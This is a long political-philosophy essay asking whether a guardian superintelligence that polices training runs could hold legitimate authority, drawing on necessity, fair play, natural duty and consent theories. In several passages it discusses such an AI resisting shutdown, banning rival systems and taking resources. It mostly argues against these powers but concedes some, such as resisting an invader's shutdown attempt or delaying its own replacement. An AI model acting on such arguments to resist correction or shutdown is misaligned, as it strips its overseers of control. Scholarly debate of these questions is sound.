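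How much surveillance is needed depends largely on how cheap the weapons are to build. Inspectors know where to look if building one takes a large factory or data center, but if people can do it in a garage, somebody has to watch nearly everyone. The cost of reaching a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, so a limit that affects a few dozen companies at first could later affect thousands of hobbyists. That would make global enforcement more necessary and much more intrusive.

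### Alternatives to a single guardian

Beth may take the car only if there is no ambulance, and Neyman himself describes several alternatives to his proposal. He thinks the proposal makes the most sense if superintelligence arrives suddenly, within a year or two of a time when people still make most important decisions. If AI improves more gradually and people don't fully trust it, he suggests a conventional treaty instead. The major powers would build more capable systems step by step, and each side could verify how the other trained them.

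He also considers replacing the single guardian with several systems with separate goals. One would protect against biological threats, another would stop people from deploying unsafe AI, and another would negotiate between countries. Or the guardian could have branches, like the US government, with one system proposing an action, a second checking that the mandate allows it, and a third carrying it out. The United States and China could also each build a watchman. The Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one the rest of the world.

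Those arrangements might prevent some abuses, and they weaken the claim that any one system must be supreme, but the programmer would still be ruled by AI systems she never accepted. Neyman's remaining alternative is a watchman that prevents wars by diplomacy. If diplomacy worked, it would weaken the case for coercion itself, because a mediator needs no right to force anyone to do anything. But it would be little help against a terrorist who doesn't want to negotiate.

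One reader doubted that countries need a superintelligence to make credible commitments. Countries could already agree to retaliate with nuclear weapons against anyone who broke a rule, so perhaps the problem is that they have no rule they all want to commit to. If so, a guardian would not solve that problem, though it might enforce an agreement with far less killing.

An alternative can weaken the case for a guardian even if it is less effective at preventing catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty with human inspectors would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and a guardian 1 in 10,000. Over a century, the total risk would be about 9.5 percent under the treaty and 1 percent under the guardian. That difference might justify a lot of coercion, but a 9 percent chance that the guardian itself went irreversibly wrong would cancel that advantage. A defender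 of the necessity account therefore has to compare the guardian's own dangers with those of the best alternative, and nobody can yet estimate either with much confidence.

The founders might also be to blame for the lack of alternatives. A writer at Econlib argues that if I can foresee that my action will lead to an emergency in which I may harm you, I should avoid it if I can, and that if I don't, I have a weaker claim to impose burdens on you later. Suppose the United States and China could have agreed on inspections but raced until only a guardian could prevent catastrophe. The rest of the world would still need rescuing, just as Amy would still need the hospital if Beth had poisoned her. Beth should probably still take the car, but she would owe Cathy much more than the cost of the gas.

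### What the emergency permits

The need to prevent a catastrophe supports some of the guardian's five powers much better than others. How well it supports a power depends on whether the task requires that power, whether the harm the power does is proportionate to the danger, and whether the power ends when the danger does.

Stopping an imminent attack is easily justified. Somebody has to intercept the virus, and destroying a weapon without injuring anyone does little harm. The guardian's power to intervene also ends when the attack does. But Anscombe and Huemer allow anyone to stop such an attack, so the need to stop it gives the guardian no special authority.

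Inspection may be just as necessary, because the guardian can't stop a plot it doesn't know about, but it is much harder to make temporary. Passengers can stop bailing once they reach land, but a guardian searching for hidden laboratories has no obvious point at which to stop. Its inspections could be narrow, though. One of Neyman's readers pointed out that a human inspector can't forget what he sees in someone's house, whereas an AI inspector could report only on weapons and have the rest of its memory erased. Another reader replied that people would have good reason to distrust a promise to search only for bioweapons, and that once such searches were normal, it would be tempting to use them for other things. The erasure would reassure the programmer only if someone other than the guardian could check that it happened.

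The case for forbidding rivals is partly circular. Christmas describes a family of theories that justify a state's monopoly on force by its unique ability to overcome the uncertainties of life without a state. A guardian might also be uniquely able to keep the peace, but partly because it stops anyone else from becoming able to, so the ban helps create the unique ability that is supposed to justify it. The argument avoids this circularity if a rival would itself be dangerous, for example because two superintelligences might fight. That would justify a ban on systems that are likely to attack, but not on a second guardian that the first could trust. Neyman's plan to raise the limit as the watchman improves would relax the ban over time but never end it, because the watchman would always stay ahead.

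An emergency also justifies resisting some attempts at shutdown, such as one by a country planning an invasion. But a right to do a task because it is necessary doesn't include a right to remain the one who does it. A surgeon may keep people out of the operating room during an operation, but she may not lock the door afterwards to stop the hospital from replacing her. If most of the world's countries had another safe arrangement ready, the guardian could no longer appeal to necessity. If they didn't, it could perhaps insist on a delay while they prepared one.

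Necessity gives the least support to a guardian's use of other people's resources. During an outbreak, the guardian might requisition the programmer's idle processors to search for a treatment, as Beth borrows the car. It should return them afterwards and pay for their use. Taking resources to improve itself is more doubtful, because a little more computing power might always make everyone safer, so this justification has no natural limit. The writer at Econlib says that a person may take someone's $1,000 to avert a physical threat, but not to make a lucrative investment. Taxing people to stay ahead of systems nobody has built yet would fall between these two cases.

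### After the emergency

Hume described Native American societies, as he understood them, in which a captain had some authority during a war and lost it when the war ended. He reasoned similarly about governments. People submit to them for security and protection, and when a ruler's oppression becomes intolerable, "the cause ceases; the effect must cease also", so they no longer have to submit.

But he noticed that people often go on following a general rule after the reasons for it have gone. He thought they make an exception for tyrants, and stop obeying them, because they have seen so many. Nobody has seen a guardian AI outlive its purpose, so people might keep obeying one from habit long after it had stopped being useful.

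The danger may never end as clearly as a war does. Once people know how to engineer a plague, they can't all forget it. If the guardian deters every attack, the peace looks the same as it would if nobody wanted to attack. After thirty quiet years, one person could conclude that the guardian is indispensable and another that it is unnecessary.

Better defenses could make a guardian unnecessary. If hospitals could make a vaccine within hours and buildings filtered viruses out of the air, ordinary police and doctors might be able to contain an engineered plague locally. A guardian that relied on necessity for its authority ought to help people develop such defenses, since it may coerce them only while nothing milder would work. Neyman sees his watchman as a transition, and says that it would let countries form a world government if they did so without coercion. But the only condition under which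 he requires it to step down is a consensus of the major powers to retire it.

Suppose that only the guardian can judge whether the danger has passed. It says that there are still plots and that publishing the details would help the plotters, which may be true. The lifeboat's passengers would be in a similar position if only the man with the gun could see the leak, and he told them every morning to keep bailing. His word may be good evidence of a leak, but his right to make them bail depends on there actually being one. If people had to obey the guardian simply because it knows best, its authority would rest on its better judgment rather than on the emergency.

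The founders could let someone else judge the danger. Neyman's idea of separate branches would help if the system that assessed the danger answered to parties outside the founding powers, including the smaller countries, and could show them the evidence in confidence. The guardian's emergency powers could also lapse every few years unless these outsiders renewed them, which would leave the burden of proof with the guardian.

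Letting all the powers lapse at once would be reckless if the danger were real. The guardian could instead give them up one at a time, starting with those least needed to prevent a catastrophe. It might first stop taxing, then stop inspecting small laboratories, and give up its ability to intercept a virus last. If an attack got further than it should have after one of these steps, the outsiders could restore the power that would have caught it.

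## Do people who benefit from enforced peace owe their share in return?

A lifeboat may stay afloat even if one passenger doesn't bail, so necessity alone may not oblige him to help. But the others could still complain that he is staying dry through their work, and the fair play account starts from that complaint. On this account, the programmer ought to respect the guardian AI's limit on training runs because other developers have respected it and she is safer as a result.

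Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, credits H. L. A. Hart with the first concise statement of the idea, in 1955. When people restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from anyone who has benefited from theirs. Officials may enforce the rules, but Hart thought people owe their obedience to the other members.

John Rawls added several conditions in 1964. The scheme must be just and benefit everyone in it, and its benefits must depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Cooperating must require some sacrifice from each person, or at least limit their freedom. It must also be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing, since otherwise nobody could take advantage of the others. Under these conditions, someone who accepts the benefits has a duty to do their part.

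Simmons doubts that people owe their share only when a scheme needs nearly everyone's cooperation. He imagines a community that keeps up its water pressure by forbidding members to water their lawns in the evening, although half of them could do so without lowering it. The rule is inefficient, but a member who waters his lawn anyway treats the others unfairly, because they have refrained from watering theirs.

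This helps explain how the programmer's run could be unfair even though her model would hurt nobody. The treaty's wide safety margin stops other people's harmless runs too. If they accept this so that everyone can have a simple limit, she would be taking a freedom that they gave up.

### The public address system

Robert Nozick thinks that people cannot acquire obligations this easily. In his best-known example, your neighbors find a public address system and use it to entertain the neighborhood. There are 364 other adults, so they put up a list that gives everyone, including you, one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes, but you would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day for them. Nozick thinks you don't have to take your turn. He also denies that a group may throw books into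 people's houses and then demand payment.

Nozick asks why, even if the broadcasts were barely worth a day of your time, you should give as much time as neighbors who love them. Simmons answers that a fair share needn't be an equal one, so perhaps you would owe an hour and the enthusiasts a day and a half. But his main reply is that Rawls's principle applies only to people who accept a benefit, and Nozick's listener has merely received one. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has benefited without accepting anything.

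Accepting a benefit is also different from consenting to the scheme that provides it. In another of Simmons's examples, a neighborhood's tap water turns yellow and the residents vote to dig a well. One man angrily refuses to take part. Once the well is running, he goes every night to take water that nobody will miss. He never consented to the scheme, but he owes a share of the work because he went out of his way to get the water.

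The water is "readily available", which means people can easily avoid it by not fetching it. Peace is what Simmons calls an open benefit, one that people can't avoid without changing how they live or, in the case of national defense, emigrating. He thinks people can accept an open benefit, but only by taking it willingly and knowingly. They must not regard it as forced on them, and they must think it worth the price and understand that it comes from other people's cooperation. Few citizens see their government's benefits this way. Many think they pay too much for them, and others think they are buying services from a central authority.

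Someone who only receives an open benefit can still look like a free rider. Simmons describes Willie, a tenant who loves his tidy neighborhood but won't spend his weekends working on it. He would rather live in an ugly neighborhood than do the work. His neighbors would probably accuse him of free riding. But a salesman who works there all day enjoys the same view, and it would be absurd to tell him to help with the work. Simmons concludes that Willie owes nothing either.

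The programmer is in Willie's position if she would rather face the risks of having no guardian than lose her training run. She would be more like the man at the well if she asked for something extra, as people ask the police to watch their house while they are away. Suppose the guardian offers to check new models for hidden flaws, and she sends it hers every month. She might then owe a share of whatever others do to keep the service going. It is less clear that she would owe it to them to respect the limit on training runs, because either the service or the limit could exist without the other.

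### Benefits that nobody can do without

In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) argues that Nozick's examples are persuasive only because the benefits are trivial. He imagines a small territory surrounded by enemies who have announced they will massacre its people. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service. One man would rather go about his business, and there are enough soldiers without him. Klosko thinks this man is obviously a free rider, although the scheme sprang up around him. He thinks the same of a driver who ignores pollution limits when the air is becoming dangerous to breathe, and of someone who waters his lawn during a drought that threatens the year's crops.

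On this account, people can owe a contribution for a benefit they never accepted if three conditions hold. The benefit must be worth the burden of providing it. It must be presumptively beneficial, meaning that everyone presumably wants it because it is necessary for an acceptable life. And the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly.

Klosko requires the benefits to clearly exceed the burdens for the community as a whole, not for each member, so a soldier may have a duty to go on a fatal mission if his commanders chose him fairly. When a Mexican army surrounded the Alamo in 1836, the defenders had so little chance of winning that Klosko thinks they could not have obliged a dissenter to stay and fight. On these grounds, people would also owe little to a guardian that would probably fail to stop a hostile superintelligence.

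Protection from invasions and engineered plagues easily counts as presumptively beneficial. Some of the guardian's other work, such as preventing premature claims to distant galaxies, probably doesn't. But Klosko thinks that a scheme that already provides indispensable benefits may require people to support less important ones too, as long as the whole package remains worthwhile and fair. His argument would allow the guardian's duties to grow, which might alarm people who had welcomed it only for basic protection.

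Simmons replied in 2005 that this is no longer really a theory of fair play. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, quotes the objection and reports similar ones from John Horton and Leslie Green. What seems to matter in the surrounded territory is how badly its people need defending. If so, the man's duty is a natural duty to help provide something essential, and it doesn't depend on what he has received. (Rawls himself later turned from fair play to a natural duty.)

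Klosko answers by comparing Anne, who lives inside the area a community defends, with Ben, who lives outside it. Neither contributes to the defense. If the duty were just to help people get what they need, the community could complain equally about both, but its complaint against Anne seems much stronger. Someone whom another country defends would owe his contribution to that country. Receiving a benefit therefore seems to help explain why people owe something and to whom.

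The comparison shows that receiving a benefit can make a difference, but not that it is enough to create a duty. Simmons could say that Anne deserves more blame only if she is glad of the protection and willing to let others pay for it. If a guardian AI covered the whole Earth, there would also be nobody in Ben's position to compare the programmer with, so it would be hard to tell whether her duty came from the protection she had received or from everyone's need for it.

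### From fair play to authority

Even if Klosko is right, he has explained only why people should contribute. Tosi (2017), in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, tries to derive a ruler's authority from the same principle. He takes this authority to include four rights: a claim to obedience, a liberty to enforce orders, a power to change people's rights and duties, and an immunity against losing these rights. The power is the hardest to explain. When a ruler issues a new order, nobody has yet benefited from other people obeying it, so nobody can owe obedience in return.

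Tosi's solution relies on Hart's phrase "according to rules". Suppose neighbors dig a well, and one of their rules lets one neighbor assign emergency repairs. The others have submitted to all the rules, including this one, so anyone who benefits from the well owes it to them to do the same. If the neighbor in charge fairly assigns someone a repair, that person has a new duty because of the order. A legislature could get its power to change the law in the same way. Other rules could settle who may enforce the law and how people may amend it.

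A guardian's founding treaty could contain a similar rule that lets it lower the limit on training runs as software improves. If other developers respected each new limit, the programmer would owe it to them to do the same. On Tosi's view this would be real authority, because the programmer's duty would come from the guardian's order and not from any danger in her run.

Zhu objects that people might repay a benefit in some other way. In one of his examples, a runner enjoys paths that his neighbors clean every Saturday, and he bakes them cakes instead of helping. The programmer might similarly offer the world her research on detecting hidden training runs while continuing her own hidden run. Tosi replies that everyone else bears the burden of having no choice about how to contribute, among other burdens. For example, a passenger who boards a train without a ticket can't make up for it by being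 pleasant to the other passengers.

In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) adds that people tend to overrate their own contributions, and that a country's defense might collapse if everyone chose how to help. He lets the runner keep baking if his neighbors are satisfied, but he thinks people must follow common rules for benefits they can't do without. That seems right for a limit on training runs, because a developer with billions of dollars to gain would be very likely to decide that her research was a fair exchange.

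Tosi leaves open whether people have to accept a benefit before they owe anything. His argument therefore gives the guardian authority over the programmer only if Klosko, or someone else, can show that receiving protection is enough. He also counts being told what to do as a burden, to be weighed with the others against the benefits. That burden is very small when someone can assign the neighbors repairs to a well, but it would be much greater if someone could rewrite the rules for every laboratory on Earth.

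### Ten companies

None of these philosophers discusses AI, so this example extends their arguments, using invented numbers. Ten companies could each build a dangerous AI system. A company that builds one earns $10 billion, but the risk of an accident costs each of the ten, including the builder, an expected $3 billion.

| What the companies do | Each company that builds | Each company that refrains |
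|---|---|---|
| All ten build | loses $20 billion | none |
| One builds, nine refrain | gains $7 billion | loses $3 billion |
| All ten refrain | none | gains and loses nothing |

Whatever the others do, a company is $7 billion better off if it builds than if it refrains, so the limit needs enforcement. Suppose nine companies refrain and the tenth builds. Each of the nine has given up $7 billion, and together they have saved the tenth $27 billion in expected accident costs. By Hart's principle, the tenth company owes them the same restraint. It should shut its system down and perhaps hand over what it has earned. It owes this to the nine companies, not to the guardian that polices the limit.

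The nine companies hardly need the principle of fair play to make this complaint, though. The tenth is putting $3 billion of risk on each of them, and people have a duty not to endanger others even if they have received nothing from them. Fairness matters more if the tenth company's system is safe. Some of the others may have given up safe systems too, because a limit with an exception for every confident developer would have protected nobody. The tenth company would be keeping a $10 billion gain like those the others gave up, while enjoying the safety their restraint provides.

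This gives the programmer a better reason to stop her harmless run than necessity could, if she owes anything for benefits she never accepted. The reason would be weaker if a test could tell safe systems from dangerous ones, because the limit would then impose a pointless sacrifice on everyone. Even then, the fair response would be for her to demand the test for all developers, not just an exemption for herself.

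A company might also lose from the arrangement. If the tenth company could earn $40 billion from its system, it would come out $10 billion ahead if all ten built, and would get nothing if all ten refrained. Nozick suggested that, at the very least, nobody should have to contribute more than a scheme is worth to them, which would exempt this company. Klosko's cost condition would not exempt it, since the ten together are still much better off refraining. *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefits Proviso Mistake* (2016) also argues that people can owe a share in a scheme that doesn't benefit them on balance. An exemption would go to whichever company had the most to gain from breaking the limit, although that company could reasonably ask the others for some compensation if it had to comply.

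### Whose sacrifice is it?

The ten companies have to hold back to be safe. A guardian AI might bear many of the other burdens itself. The watchman in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would do its own watching and might fund itself. If a machine clears the snow from a street at no expense or trouble to anyone, a resident who walks down it isn't exploiting her neighbors. She might owe the machine some gratitude if it were a being that could make sacrifices. But as Tosi says about getting help to start a car, gratitude has no rules about exactly what one owes.

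Freedom is the main thing people would sacrifice under a guardian. Developers would give up large training runs, and countries would give up wars they might have won. Fair play therefore supports the ban on rivals better than it supports the guardian's other powers. It gives some support to inspections, if the guardian inspects the founders' laboratories as thoroughly as everyone else's. It supports a tax only if the guardian needs the money and other people are paying. Stopping an imminent attack can be justified without appealing to fair play.

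This argument gives the least support to the power to resist shutdown. If people owe their restraint to each other, they can presumably release each other from it, as the neighbors can agree to fill in their well. Tosi might answer that the scheme's rules can determine who may end it. But he derives all of a ruler's rights from what the participants owe one another, so the ruler would seem to have no rights left if every participant wanted to stop.

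A duty to show the same restraint as others is also narrower than a duty to obey the guardian. Suppose the guardian tells the programmer to stop publishing her research and asks nothing similar of anyone else. If she has kept to the limit and let the inspectors in, she has already done what other people have done for her. Under Tosi's theory, she would have to comply only if the scheme's rules gave the guardian this power and the others had also submitted to it.

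It is also doubtful that people are sacrificing anything for each other if the guardian leaves them no choice. When a prisoner escapes, the other prisoners can't complain that he has failed to serve his fair share. Simmons thinks a fair play account could apply only to a reasonably democratic society, because only there can people see political life as a voluntary joint venture. But the conscripts in Klosko's surrounded territory have no choice either, and they can still resent a man who hides from the draft. The difference seems to be that the conscripts are protecting one another, and most of them would probably want a draft if asked.

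Developers under a guardian could be like the conscripts if most of them supported the limit and knew what the others were giving up. A guardian that silently disabled chips would make this less likely, because the programmer would never see that a laboratory in another country had lost a run too.

### The founders' share

Klosko's third condition, that a scheme must share its burdens fairly, could be the hardest for a guardian to meet. Suppose two large fishing fleets fill their freezers and then propose a ban on fishing. The ban treats every boat alike, but the two fleets can go on selling fish for years. A limit on training runs would be similar if the United States and China signed the treaty after building very capable systems. They would give up a lot, since they were ahead, but they would keep the income from their existing systems, and each would have a veto over changes to the rules.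 The programmer's country would give up its chance to catch up without getting that income or a veto.

Unequal burdens can be fair. Klosko points out that some soldiers die while others have fairly pleasant jobs, and that both may still have a duty to serve if there were good grounds for assigning their tasks. The founders might have good grounds for keeping their systems, for example if the guardian depended on them, but they would have a much weaker case for keeping all the income.

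Klosko thinks people lose their obligations to a scheme if its burdens are unfair. Simmons suggests instead that people who accept a scheme's benefits owe a share of its burdens proportional to their share of the benefits, even if the scheme is unjust. A government could follow this rule by charging some people less tax. But the programmer can't obey a fifth of a ban, so the founders would have to offset her burden in another way. They could pay her country part of what their systems earn, or let its developers use those systems cheaply.

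Fairness also depends on who decides. In one of Klosko's examples, Clara's neighbors spend a weekend trimming the local trees, then tell her to repay them by painting the firehouse red. Even if painting is no more work than trimming, the demand is unfair because they chose both jobs and she had no say. When a benefit is indispensable, he thinks people should settle disagreements over what each person owes democratically, since everyone is biased in their own favor and nobody can prove what a fair share is. In a note he adds that the need for fairness could rule out undemocratic procedures.

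A treaty that the major powers write for everyone looks a lot like the demand to paint the firehouse. Its defenders could reply that the danger left no time to consult eight billion people. That might excuse the first limit on training runs, but not refusing to let anyone else help revise it over the next thirty years.

Fair play may create stronger duties for the founders than for anyone else. They wanted the peace, knew what it depended on and thought it worth the burdens, so they have accepted it even by Simmons's strict standard. If smaller countries keep to the limit without having signed anything, the founders benefit from restraint that those countries never promised. A founder that secretly trained a larger model would then wrong the programmer as well as its treaty partners, and she would have a right to demand that it stop.

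## Is there a duty to support a just guardian that no one chose?

Rawls first thought that fair play explained why citizens should obey the law. By the time he published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, he had changed his mind, because he could find no plausible sense in which most people voluntarily accept the benefits of a political system they are born into. Simmons reports that Rawls still thought fair play could bind people who take special advantage of the system, for example by running for office. For everyone else, he relied on a natural duty of justice, which binds people regardless of what they have agreed to.

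The duty requires people to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". It also requires them to help establish just institutions that don't exist yet, at least when this places little burden on them. An existing institution counts as just if it is as just as it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances.

If a guardian AI is just, this duty could require the programmer to comply with its limit on training runs, even if her own run is harmless. Before the guardian existed, the duty might have required her to help create it, though probably not if that meant giving up her career.

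Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society would want a natural duty to support just institutions, partly to be sure that their fellow citizens were bound too. That reason is weaker under a guardian, which could make everyone comply whether or not they felt bound. He also thought people don't need consent to protect them from unjust rulers, because the duty never binds anyone to such rulers. Simmons replies that consent also protects people from just governments they don't want.

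### A bill from Montana

Simmons agrees that everyone should support just institutions and help to create them, as long as it isn't very inconvenient. But he gives two reasons for denying that everyone has to comply with them.

One objection to such a duty is the particularity problem. Simmons points out that if people should support a government because it is just, an American has the same reason to support just institutions in Sweden as to support those at home. But people usually think of political obligation as a special tie to their own country. It can include serving in the army or on a jury when required, and nobody can promise that to every just state.

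Simmons also objects that Rawls's phrase "apply to us" needs explaining. The phrase seems to settle which just institutions a person must support, since Swedish law doesn't apply to someone in Ohio. But Simmons imagines that some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, creates jobs and pays unemployment benefits, distributing all of these strictly according to justice. One day it expands eastward and asks a philosopher who never joined to pay dues. The institute applies to him in a weak sense, because it is for philosophers and he is one, but Simmons thinks he clearly has no duty to pay.

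Simmons then changes the example to make the institute more like a state. Social pressure forces all philosophers to move to a reservation in Gary, Indiana, where the institute has a squad of "hard-nosed Kantians" to punish anyone who plagiarizes, commits a modal fallacy or discusses Merleau-Ponty. Children born there count as philosophers unless they give up the contemplative life and leave. The institute now applies to them territorially, because they live where it enforces its rules. He thinks this creates no duty to comply either, because nobody is responsible for where they were born.

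In A. John Simmons's terms, an institution applies to someone strongly only if she has done something to tie herself to it, such as joining, holding office or accepting its benefits. But then her duty comes from what she did, not from the institution's justice.

The guardian's order to the programmer looks a lot like the bill from Montana, because the guardian's founders wrote rules for people who train large models and she happens to be one. Her grandchildren would be like the children in Gary, except that her grandchildren could not leave.

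### Insiders and outsiders

Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, defends Rawls, starting with a case that consent and fair play can't explain. In July 1985, French agents blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, killing an activist. The bombing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had no laws. French officials then hindered the police investigation, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. That was also wrong, although the officials had never agreed to support New Zealand's courts and had probably never benefited from them. Waldron concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

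New Zealanders owe their courts more than this. To explain why, Waldron imagines a father, Hobbes, who divides a cake equally among his five children. Calvin, who lives next door, points out that equal shares for everyone would include him. Hobbes answers that his principle covers only his own children. Waldron calls such a principle "range-limited", and it may be fair if Calvin has already had cake at home.

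People within the range of a principle are insiders to the institution that carries it out. They must take no more than their fair share and accept the institution's rulings when they disagree about what that share is. Outsiders only have to refrain from sabotaging the institution. For example, a New Zealander has to accept her tax tribunal's decision, while a Parisian only has to avoid interfering with the tribunal. On this account, an institution applies to someone if part of its purpose is to treat her claims justly alongside the others it deals with.

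Waldron adds that people have these duties only to an institution that is effective and legitimate. By "legitimate" he means that there is a good reason to recognize it rather than a rival as the institution that should do justice in a territory. Rivals would probably fight, and even two just schemes may not work side by side, as when one has people drive on the left and the other on the right. Anything that makes one organization stand out can settle which one to recognize. Majority support is enough, because people are nominating an institution, not promising to obey it. Waldron thinks being dominant and unchallenged is usually enough too.

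Waldron answers the Montana case by saying that the institute runs its affairs fairly but isn't doing anything that justice requires, since nobody is entitled to have philosophers helped. If it instead helped homeless people who were entitled to more than they were getting, and no other organization was dealing with the problem, he thinks people might have to send whatever contribution it set. He admits that this is uncomfortable, but wonders how much of the discomfort comes from "our bad faith about justice".

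A guardian AI is more like the institute for the homeless, because preventing genocide and engineered plagues is surely something justice requires. Waldron thinks such tasks matter enough for an institution to impose duties on people without asking them. According to *Authority, Plurality and Anarchist Scepticism*, Simmons also accepts that justice makes demands on people, but he thinks respect for their autonomy defeats those demands.

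### If there is only one guardian

If the whole Earth has only one guardian, the programmer can't ask why she should support it instead of an equally just one in Sweden. A general duty to support just guardians would be a duty to support that one, so the particularity problem seems to disappear.

Simmons says that if only one state were just, a general duty of justice could give people a reason to support only that state. But this would be an accident, and people don't normally think their political obligations depend on whether another just state exists. The guardian's lack of rivals would not be an accident, because it forbids anyone to build another guardian. As with the necessity account, however, it can't base its claim to support on a condition it created.

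Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, doubts that a theory of political obligation has to solve the particularity problem. Simmons distrusts the popular belief in a duty to obey the law because people in power have an interest in encouraging it. Walton finds it puzzling that Simmons then relies on the equally popular belief in a special bond with one's own state. Walton thinks a person could have duties to several institutions, including international ones, and would have to weigh them when they conflicted, as with other moral duties.

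The programmer could easily face such a conflict, because a single guardian would still coexist with nearly two hundred governments. Suppose her government is just and orders her to finish the run because its hospitals need the model, while the guardian orders her to stop. When two organizations compete, Waldron suggests supporting the more powerful or the more popular. The guardian is more powerful than her government, but her government may be much more popular in her country. Waldron doesn't say which should count for more, so the particularity problem arises again between the guardian and a state.

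A treaty could give the guardian final authority only over catastrophic risks. That would settle many cases, but her government could still deny that her model posed such a risk.

### Whose claims does the guardian consider?

Even if no government objected, the application problem would remain. A guardian that enforces its rules everywhere applies to everyone in the territorial sense, but for Simmons the size of the territory makes no difference to whether people have a duty to support it.

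On Waldron's account, the programmer's duty depends largely on how the guardian treats her. If it weighed the value of her research against its risks, shared out the permitted computing power fairly among developers, and heard her appeal, she would be an insider and would have to accept its rulings, including some that stopped harmless runs.

The guardian in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is not clearly like this. It deals mainly with countries, and Neyman suggests that one way to interpret its instructions is through a bargain that gives powerful countries more weight. If it considers the programmer only as a possible source of danger, she is an outsider, like the Parisian. She mustn't sabotage its work, but she doesn't have to accept its supervision, and a harmless run isn't sabotage.

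Waldron adds in a footnote that outsiders can sometimes justly demand to become insiders. If a Bangladeshi interferes with a rich country's system of distribution to bring about a just global one, there may be no moral basis for condemning this. Smaller countries could defend themselves in the same way if they refused to cooperate with the guardian's inspections until they had a vote on its rules, as long as their refusal didn't leave anyone open to attack.

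Waldron's test of effectiveness is also less informative about a guardian than about a state, because a guardian could be completely effective even if everyone hated it. If dominance is enough for legitimacy, a just guardian that seized power yesterday has a claim to people's allegiance today. Waldron says defenders of natural duty must at some point simply insist that an organization can impose itself on people in this way.

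They also have to say how just it must be. Walton complains that Rawls says little about this, beyond excluding societies run for narrow class interests and those that permanently deprive a minority of basic liberties. Walton proposes that institutions are just enough if keeping them is more likely to promote justice than replacing or abolishing them.

This is a sensible test for most governments, but a guardian that resists shutdown might pass it for a bad reason. If any attempt to replace it would cause a terrible conflict, keeping it would nearly always be better for justice, even if it ruled quite badly. The harder it fought to stay, the stronger people's duty to obey it would become. To avoid rewarding this, the test would have to leave out the harm the guardian would do by resisting.

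### Kant's neighbors

Waldron's argument for a single judge comes from Kant, who thought that people living "unavoidably side by side" had a duty to leave the state of nature and accept common laws. They had this duty even if they were all good-natured and righteous, because each would still act on his own opinion of what was just and nobody could feel safe from the others.

In Waldron's version, the duty begins with near neighbors, whose conflicts are the most frequent and dangerous, and extends to people farther away as conflicts with them arise. This explains why New Zealanders and the French could reasonably set up separate legal systems. The same reasoning may also support a guardian AI. Someone who can release an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence is in effect everyone's neighbor, so the whole world might now need a common judge for such dangers.

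Kant thought that people may compel their neighbors to join them in a legal order, but he also held that one person's will can't by itself put everyone else under a duty. If a farmer fences off a field and tells everyone to keep out, he is giving orders to his equals. Only a common will, which represents everyone and binds him too, can turn his claim into a right that others must respect.

The founders of a guardian are like two large farmers who hire a judge for the whole valley. The judge may be honest and the valley may badly need one, but the smaller farmers still have to live by an arrangement that two of their neighbors made. A Kantian could perhaps accept the judge temporarily, if the two farmers were giving the valley the power to appoint judges as fast as they safely could. Neyman's amendment rule doesn't meet this condition, because it leaves control of the guardian with the major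 powers.

Kant was also more cautious about compelling states than about compelling individuals. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that states already have a legal order at home, so others may not force them into a larger one. He preferred a league that states joined freely, and he feared that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. A guardian that worked perfectly might never collapse, but if it became despotic, its stability would make the despotism last longer.

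### The flight attendant

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) tries to keep a role for consent without requiring anyone to give it. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. If authority always requires consent, she has no authority over him, and he has escaped it by being despicable.

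Estlund finds this hard to believe. Everyone agrees that consent can be void, for instance when someone gives it under threat. He suggests that a refusal can be void too, if it was wrong to refuse. Joe then has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. It is a form of hypothetical consent, but it depends on what Joe ought to agree to, not what he would agree to. It makes no difference whether anyone asked him, since he would have been under the attendant's authority whatever he said.

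Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, describes a similar leader, who seizes control in an emergency like those in zombie films. The group ought to obey her because she tells them to do the right things. Maring argues that every theory that gives her authority without a voluntary act by the group fails. Estlund's best evidence against this is a case where the attendant is slightly wrong. She sends Joe for bandages, but Joe correctly believes that they should first secure any fresh water. Estlund thinks that Joe should still get the bandages because she is in charge, unless the stakes are especially high.

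That is very close to the programmer's harmless run. If she would have been wrong to refuse the guardian's authority, she may have to respect a limit that it has set a little too low. But Joe has to take orders for only a few hours, from a trained person who has no power over him afterwards, while she would be accepting a supervisor for life that she could never dismiss. Estlund himself says that a valuable goal isn't enough. Even if someone's religion were true and a temple to their god would be a great achievement, you wouldn't have to obey their orders to help build it. The programmer might be wrong to refuse a guardian that answered to independent courts and gave her country a vote, and still be entitled to refuse one that did neither.

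Normative consent would also give the guardian less than it needs. Suppose you have lent me your car several times, and I refuse to lend you mine for a trip to the movies although I'm not using it. I am wrong to refuse, but my refusal still counts, so you may not take the car. Estlund isn't sure which wrongful refusals count and which are void, but he notes that a void refusal of authority creates only a duty to obey, and doesn't permit anyone to interfere with a person or her property. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, likewise distinguishes the power to create duties from the permission to enforce commands. So the programmer might have to stop her run when the guardian told her to, but the guardian would need a separate justification to cut her power. Wellman's duty of rescue could supply one in an emergency.

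In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank argues that a duty to consent either repeats a duty I already have or leaves me a choice about how to fulfill it. I already have a duty not to kill you for pleasure, so a duty to consent to not killing you would add nothing. If I have agreed to lend my neighbors one garden tool a month, I have to consent to lending something, but I can choose which tool.

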